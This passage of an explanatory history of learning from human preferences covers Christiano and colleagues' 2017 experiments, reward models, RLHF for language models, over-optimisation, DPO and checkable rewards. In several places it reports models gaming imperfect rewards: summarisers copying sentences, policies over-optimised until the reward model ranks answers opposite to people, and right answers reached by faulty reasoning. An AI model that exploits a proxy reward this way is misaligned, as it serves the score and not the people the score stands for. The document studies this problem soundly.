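1. The policy acts in the game or simulator, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from this behaviour and sends them to a person, who chooses the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell".
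3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the answers collected so far.

The judges kept comparing clips of new behaviour, and their answers were used to update the reward. The two clips in a pair usually began in different situations, because the researchers did not assume that they could restart the system from any situation they chose.

The reward model gives each step a number. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of these numbers over the two clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 is

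P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

The predicted probability that a person prefers one clip to another follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with each clip's total reward as its score. Training adjusts the learned rewards to make people's actual answers as probable as possible. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards pairs marked "can't tell".

The judges compare whole clips and never say which moment decided their choice. Suppose that in Pong, a simple table tennis game, clips where the ball gets past the paddle usually lose the comparison. These clips may have little else in common, so the reward function that best fits the judges' choices gives low rewards to the moments around the miss. The policy then receives a reward at every step.

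Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, whatever the clips show:

P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.05

The prediction now always stays between 5% and 95%, which limits how much a judge's mistake can change the model. Suppose the model scores one clip 10 points above the other and the judge presses the wrong key. The plain formula gives that answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the model would have to change a lot to fit it. With the correction, the probability is about 1 in 20.

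In most experiments the system trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers and averaged their normalised outputs. It drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, used all three models to predict each answer, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the models predicted a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a person would prefer clip 1, the system would choose that pair before one with predictions of 50%, 55% and 60%.

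### Simulated robots

The first tests used eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward. Each task had a known reward, which the researchers hid from the learner and used only to measure the results. Contractors unfamiliar with the algorithm answered most of the questions, taking 3 to 5 seconds on each. One of the researchers answered the questions for two of the tasks.

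With 700 comparisons, the learners nearly matched ones trained on the true reward, though their progress was less steady. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated answers based on the true reward to equally efficient, except on one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant. Human answers did better there, apparently because the contractors were told to prefer clips where the robot stood upright, which helped it learn to move. Each human result came from a single run, so small differences between people and simulated judges may be due to chance.

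The contractors also had to follow set criteria rather than their own taste. For the hopping robot, they had to prefer the clip where its centre moved further to the right, and use its height as a tiebreaker. The results show that a few hundred choices can convey a goal that someone has already put into words, but they are weaker evidence that choices can convey a goal nobody can define.

With 1,400 simulated answers, the learners did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward also credits behaviour that usually comes before a reward, so the policy gets useful signals earlier. In the conference version of the paper, they added that the difference might instead come from changes in the scale of the rewards or in a setting that encourages exploration.

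### Atari games

Contractors played each of seven Atari video games for five minutes, then compared clips of the learner's play. The researchers blacked out the score so that the reward model could not use it. Each game took 5,500 human comparisons. With two 25-step clips per comparison, these covered at most 275,000 steps, about half a per cent of the 50 million steps the learner trained for.

With 3,300 simulated answers, the learner did as well or nearly as well in BeamRider and Pong as one trained on the true score. In Seaquest and Qbert it approached that level more slowly, and in Space Invaders and Breakout it improved a great deal but never reached it. Human answers usually worked as well as the same number of simulated answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues attributed the shortfall to labelling errors, disagreements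 between contractors and the uneven pace of their work.

In Qbert, where a character hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks, the learner trained on human answers could not finish the first level. The researchers suspected that short clips of this game are hard to judge. In Enduro, a racing game, training on human answers worked better than training on the true score. A learner that explores at random seldom passes another car, so it rarely earns points, but the contractors tended to prefer any progress towards passing one.

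Five hours of answers for one game would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. Reducing the number of questions much further would therefore have saved little money.

### A backflip without a written reward

The researchers also trained three behaviours for which they had no reward function. The one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time from about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run forward on one leg from another 800. The Enduro learner learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300, though changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

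These examples come closest to the purpose of the method but are also the least rigorous tests. The researchers gave all the feedback themselves, and the evidence of success is video of the results, because there was no true reward to measure them against.

### What happened when parts were removed

Christiano and colleagues used simulated answers to rerun the experiments with individual parts of the system removed. Choosing questions by disagreement, which they called a crude approximation, was unreliable, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. One possible reason is that three models can disagree about a pair because the clips are odd or confusing, and the answer may then provide little information about the behaviour that matters. APRIL's rule also takes into account how good a candidate might turn out to be. Christiano and colleagues cited it as an example of choosing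 questions by the expected value of the information, which they thought would be ideal but left to future work.

Collecting all the comparisons at the start caused a more serious failure. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model was trained only on comparisons of early play, so it captured only part of the goal, and training then optimized the policy for that part. ELVIS's reward formula, which Walker did not refit, had the same weakness in principle.

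The researchers had chosen comparisons because they found that people gave them more consistently than scores. They tested this choice without human scores, by training one version of the reward model to predict the true total reward of each clip. In the robotics tasks this worked much worse than predicting comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. Neither approach was consistently better in Atari, where the system reduced every reward to little more than its sign. Since comparisons worked better in robotics than even perfectly accurate scores, human inconsistency can't fully explain their advantage.

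Clips also worked much better than single frames in the robotics tasks. A longer clip gave more information per answer but less per frame, and judges needed some time to understand even a very short one. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which judges spent most of their time watching rather than getting oriented.

### Which earlier work the 2017 paper built on

Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and colleagues, including APRIL, and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson and colleagues. The main changes were larger networks, harder tasks and short clips in place of whole runs. They estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had, using less than ten times as much human time. They also cite *Preference-based reinforcement learning*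 (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012), a journal version of the work on comparing actions, though they took less from it.

The 2017 paper cites three sources for its probability formula: Bradley and Terry's 1952 article, Luce's book and Elo's book on chess ratings. It compares the difference between two clips' rewards to the difference between two players' ratings. It does not cite Thurstone or Zermelo.

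Christiano and colleagues cite other work to draw a contrast with their own. They cite Ng and Russell's work on inverse reinforcement learning as an option for tasks that people can demonstrate, and Knox and Stone's TAMER as an earlier system that learned a reward function from people, but in much simpler settings. In the conference version, they also contrast their comparisons with TAMER's ratings. These citations show that the researchers knew the work, but not that they took part of their method from it.

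Christiano and colleagues cite nothing by Tesauro, Isbell, Thomaz or Walker, but their reward model closely resembles Tesauro's backgammon network of 1988. Both score two items with the same function and turn the difference into a probability that one is better. The resemblance could have arisen without influence, because replacing the Bradley-Terry model's table of strengths with a neural network leads to this design. Tesauro used the scores to pick moves directly, whereas Christiano and colleagues used them as a reward to maximise over many steps. Walker's ELVIS had also learned from a reward fitted to human judgements.

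Even when one paper cites another, a similar method may have a different purpose. Knox and Stone had removed the end of the task, which stopped their robot from circling for praise. The 2017 Atari learner also never received a signal that a game had ended, so it experienced one continuous game. Christiano and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Knox and Stone on learning from long-term human reward, but they say they hid the end of each game because it would have given the learner information about its goal that should have come only from people.

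The earlier work may have influenced the 2017 experiments indirectly, even where the 2017 paper doesn't cite it. Stone, for example, had worked on both Cobot and TAMER. The 2017 paper also cites a 2012 paper by Hiroaki Sugiyama and colleagues on learning dialogue control from preferences, a problem close to Walker's. But the 2017 paper credits its method to Akrour, Wilson and the statistics of paired comparison.

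## What language-model training took from the early work

Two years after the Atari experiments, Christiano and other OpenAI researchers replaced the video clips with text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), people read the beginning of a passage from a book and picked the best of four possible continuations. About 5,000 of these choices were enough to train GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, to write in a more positive tone. Judges preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

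The training worked less well for summaries. Models trained on 60,000 human choices mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The researchers had told the judges to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. Some judges looked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, which may have taught the models to copy. People preferred the models' summaries to those by human writers, but not to the article's first three sentences.

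Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked more closely with their judges and kept checking how often the judges agreed with the researchers. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the trained model's summaries 61% of the time over those written by the posts' authors. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitating human summaries. Some of this advantage came from length, since the models had learned to write longer summaries.

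Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from a few tasks to almost any request from OpenAI's customers. They first trained their model, InstructGPT, to imitate answers that contractors had written, then trained a reward model on rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking covered four to nine answers and so gave 6 to 36 pairs, for a total of roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million. Judges preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

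Language-model training kept demonstrations, but only as examples for the model to copy. Lambert observes that writing on RLHF seldom mentions inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, even though it is closely related to fitting a reward model.

### The loss function and Tesauro's network

The reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y). Training adjusts it to reduce a quantity called the loss, which for each pair of answers is

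loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

where σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley-Terry probability of the judge's actual choice, with a logarithm and a minus sign, so the smallest total loss gives the best fit. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the model gave the judge's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. The second pair also changes the model nearly three times as much.

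Tesauro's mirrored backgammon network of 1988 minimised this same loss if he used a logistic output and a logarithmic measure of error, though he specified neither. Language-model training uses the same form of comparison but differs from his work in almost every other respect.

| | Tesauro, 1988 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Items compared | Two positions reachable with the same roll | Two answers to the same prompt |
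| Judges | One expert, recording his own moves | About 40 contractors, ranking a model's answers |
| Input | 289 numbers describing the board | The full text of prompt and answer |
| Weights | About 300 | 6 billion |
| Use of the score | Pick a legal move | Reward for training another model |

Tesauro treated all the pairs from one decision as separate evidence. When Ouyang and colleagues did the same and shuffled all their pairs together, the reward model overfitted, learning the particular examples too closely to judge new ones well. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

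The language-model papers cite different origins. Ouyang and colleagues trace their method to the 2017 experiments, and Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward model to learning to rank, the search-engine research that includes RankNet.

### A penalty for straying

Reinforcement learning pushes a language model towards whatever the reward model overrates, including text unlike any that the judges compared. All three OpenAI teams therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

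R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy writes answer y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model writes it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made some answer 1,000 times as probable as it was. The logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so the answer loses 0.69 points, and making it this common is worthwhile only if the reward model scores it that much higher than the alternatives. The average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

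Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's answers varied and close to the kind of text the reward model had learned to judge. In the work of Ziegler and colleagues, judges rated only the style of a continuation, so the penalty also had to keep it coherent and on topic.

Stiennon and colleagues tested the effect of weakening the penalty by training a series of policies against one reward model and asking people to judge the summaries. The summaries improved at first but got worse with more training against the score, until the reward model's ranking was roughly the reverse of people's.

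Human judgements are too expensive for measuring this precisely. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It judged pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from its judgements. The researchers then trained policies on the smaller models' scores, without a penalty, and tracked the gold score. It rose and then fell while the smaller model's score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

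gold score = d (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the score peaks at 1.8 when d is 4.5, and is back where it started when d is 12.2. The formula implies that a policy loses everything it gained once d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak, whatever the two constants are.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave a higher peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. The simulated robots of 2017 had needed only 700, which suggests that their goals were much simpler.

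Gao and colleagues also tested the penalty and found that, at any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without it. The penalty therefore worked like stopping the training early. They warned that this result could depend on their settings. The gold model is only a substitute for people, but the experiment with human judges had shown the same rise and fall.

### Preferences without a separate reward model

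Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, fitted the policy to the comparisons directly. For any reward r, the best policy under the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ × e^(r/β), which resembles the exponential rule for taxi routes. Rearranging this shows which reward a given policy would be best for: β log(π/π₀), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term is very hard to calculate, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so it cancels out. The loss becomes

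loss = −log σ(β log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)])

and the language model serves as its own reward model. Training raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, with no reinforcement learning. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, this did at least as well as RLHF at controlling tone, summarising and answering single questions. It is closer to Tesauro's program in one respect, because comparisons train the player itself.

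Over-optimisation remains a problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits direct alignment methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the same rise and fall with and without a reward model, and notes that Gao and colleagues did not identify an explicit law for how this pattern depends on the number of comparisons.

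### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check a language model's answer. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a few lines of code can compare it with the model's and give a reward of 1 or 0. A proof checker can verify a formal proof line by line. TD-Gammon similarly learned from the results of its games, and both approaches have the advantage that nobody has to judge the attempts.

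Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give the example of AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then produced some 100 million more by reinforcement learning with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

A single training run can combine checkable rewards with preferences. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used both for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. In the last stage of training, fixed rules checked the answers to problems in mathematics, programming and logic, while reward models scored the answers to general requests. Other developers may combine the two kinds of reward differently. Preferences can also come from a language model. Rafailov and colleagues describe work in which people write a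 rubric, for example on harmlessness, and the model uses it to compare answers.

Applying both rewards to the same answer is harder. Suppose a correct solution earns 1 point and a reward model adds up to 2 points for a clear explanation. A clear wrong answer can then score higher than a confusing correct one. Someone has to decide how much clarity should count relative to correctness. PARADISE was an attempt to settle this kind of trade-off with callers' ratings.

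### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

David Silver, who worked on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who published the TD(λ) rule, want AI systems to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. In RLHF, they argue, an expert usually decides whether an answer is good before anyone has acted on it. They believe this "prejudgement" limits what the learner can achieve, because it can't discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what actually happened.

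A grounded reward can still come from a person. In their example, someone who eats a cake and says it was tasty gives a grounded reward, while an expert who only reads the recipe does not. By this standard, ELVIS's callers gave grounded rewards, since they rated calls they had just made, but TAMER's trainers often did not.

Backgammon supports the argument that human feedback puts a ceiling on what a program can learn, since one trained on experts' judgements would have learned to avoid TD-Gammon's opening move. But people can often recognise work better than their own, so the ceiling is higher for comparisons than for demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues' models wrote summaries that people preferred to the human ones, although Reddit users rather than professional writers had written those, so the standard was not very high.

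But many goals have no checker, as with Lambert's goldfish poems. Ouyang and colleagues' records give an idea of how common such goals are. About 57% of the requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% were for classification or question answering. The requests came from OpenAI's customers before 2022, and the balance may have shifted since.

Silver and Sutton accept that no single measurement can express everything a user might want. They suggest a neural network that selects and combines measurements to suit the request. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, then adjust the combination over time based on the user's reported satisfaction. This resembles PARADISE, whose formulas could stop predicting satisfaction when the system's behaviour changed. Continual adjustment might fix that, but the system would still be judged by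 a person's satisfaction, which is easier to influence than the result of a game.

*"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a response on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argues that the proposal does not solve the problem of giving a system the goals its designers intend. The response concerns future systems in which reinforcement learning plays a far more central role.

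### Where the backgammon comparison fails

In backgammon the reward and the goal are the same. Most of the measurements Silver and Sutton list are only correlated with a goal. A lower resting heart rate often means better fitness, but some drugs lower it too. Their list also includes sales and likes, and Stiennon and colleagues had already cited YouTube recommendations that promote click-bait as a result of optimising simple measures. In mathematics the reward is closer to the goal, but checking only the final number also rewards correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. A proof checker prevents this, provided that someone has stated the problem correctly in formal terms.

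The starting points also differ. Random play in backgammon still produces a winner, but a model that wrote random text would almost never prove a theorem, so its rewards would all be zero and it would have nothing to learn from. It has to learn from human writing before any of its attempts are likely to succeed. AlphaProof combined a language model already trained on text with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. KnightCap is a better precedent than TD-Gammon because it learned chess quickly only when its programmers gave it sensible values for the pieces.

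Self-play also gave TD-Gammon an opponent that improved at the same rate as it did. But a mathematics problem does not get harder as the model improves. If the model solves a problem every time, or never, all its attempts earn the same reward, so the rewards don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. A person or another program has to keep supplying problems of the right difficulty.

Finally, TD-Gammon could play more than a million games because a simulated game is fast and harms nobody. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning did not move from closed simulations to open-ended real-world problems. One of their examples is a scientific agent whose reward is based on measured carbon dioxide levels. The reward might take years to arrive, and the agent would then have to work out how much of the change it had caused.
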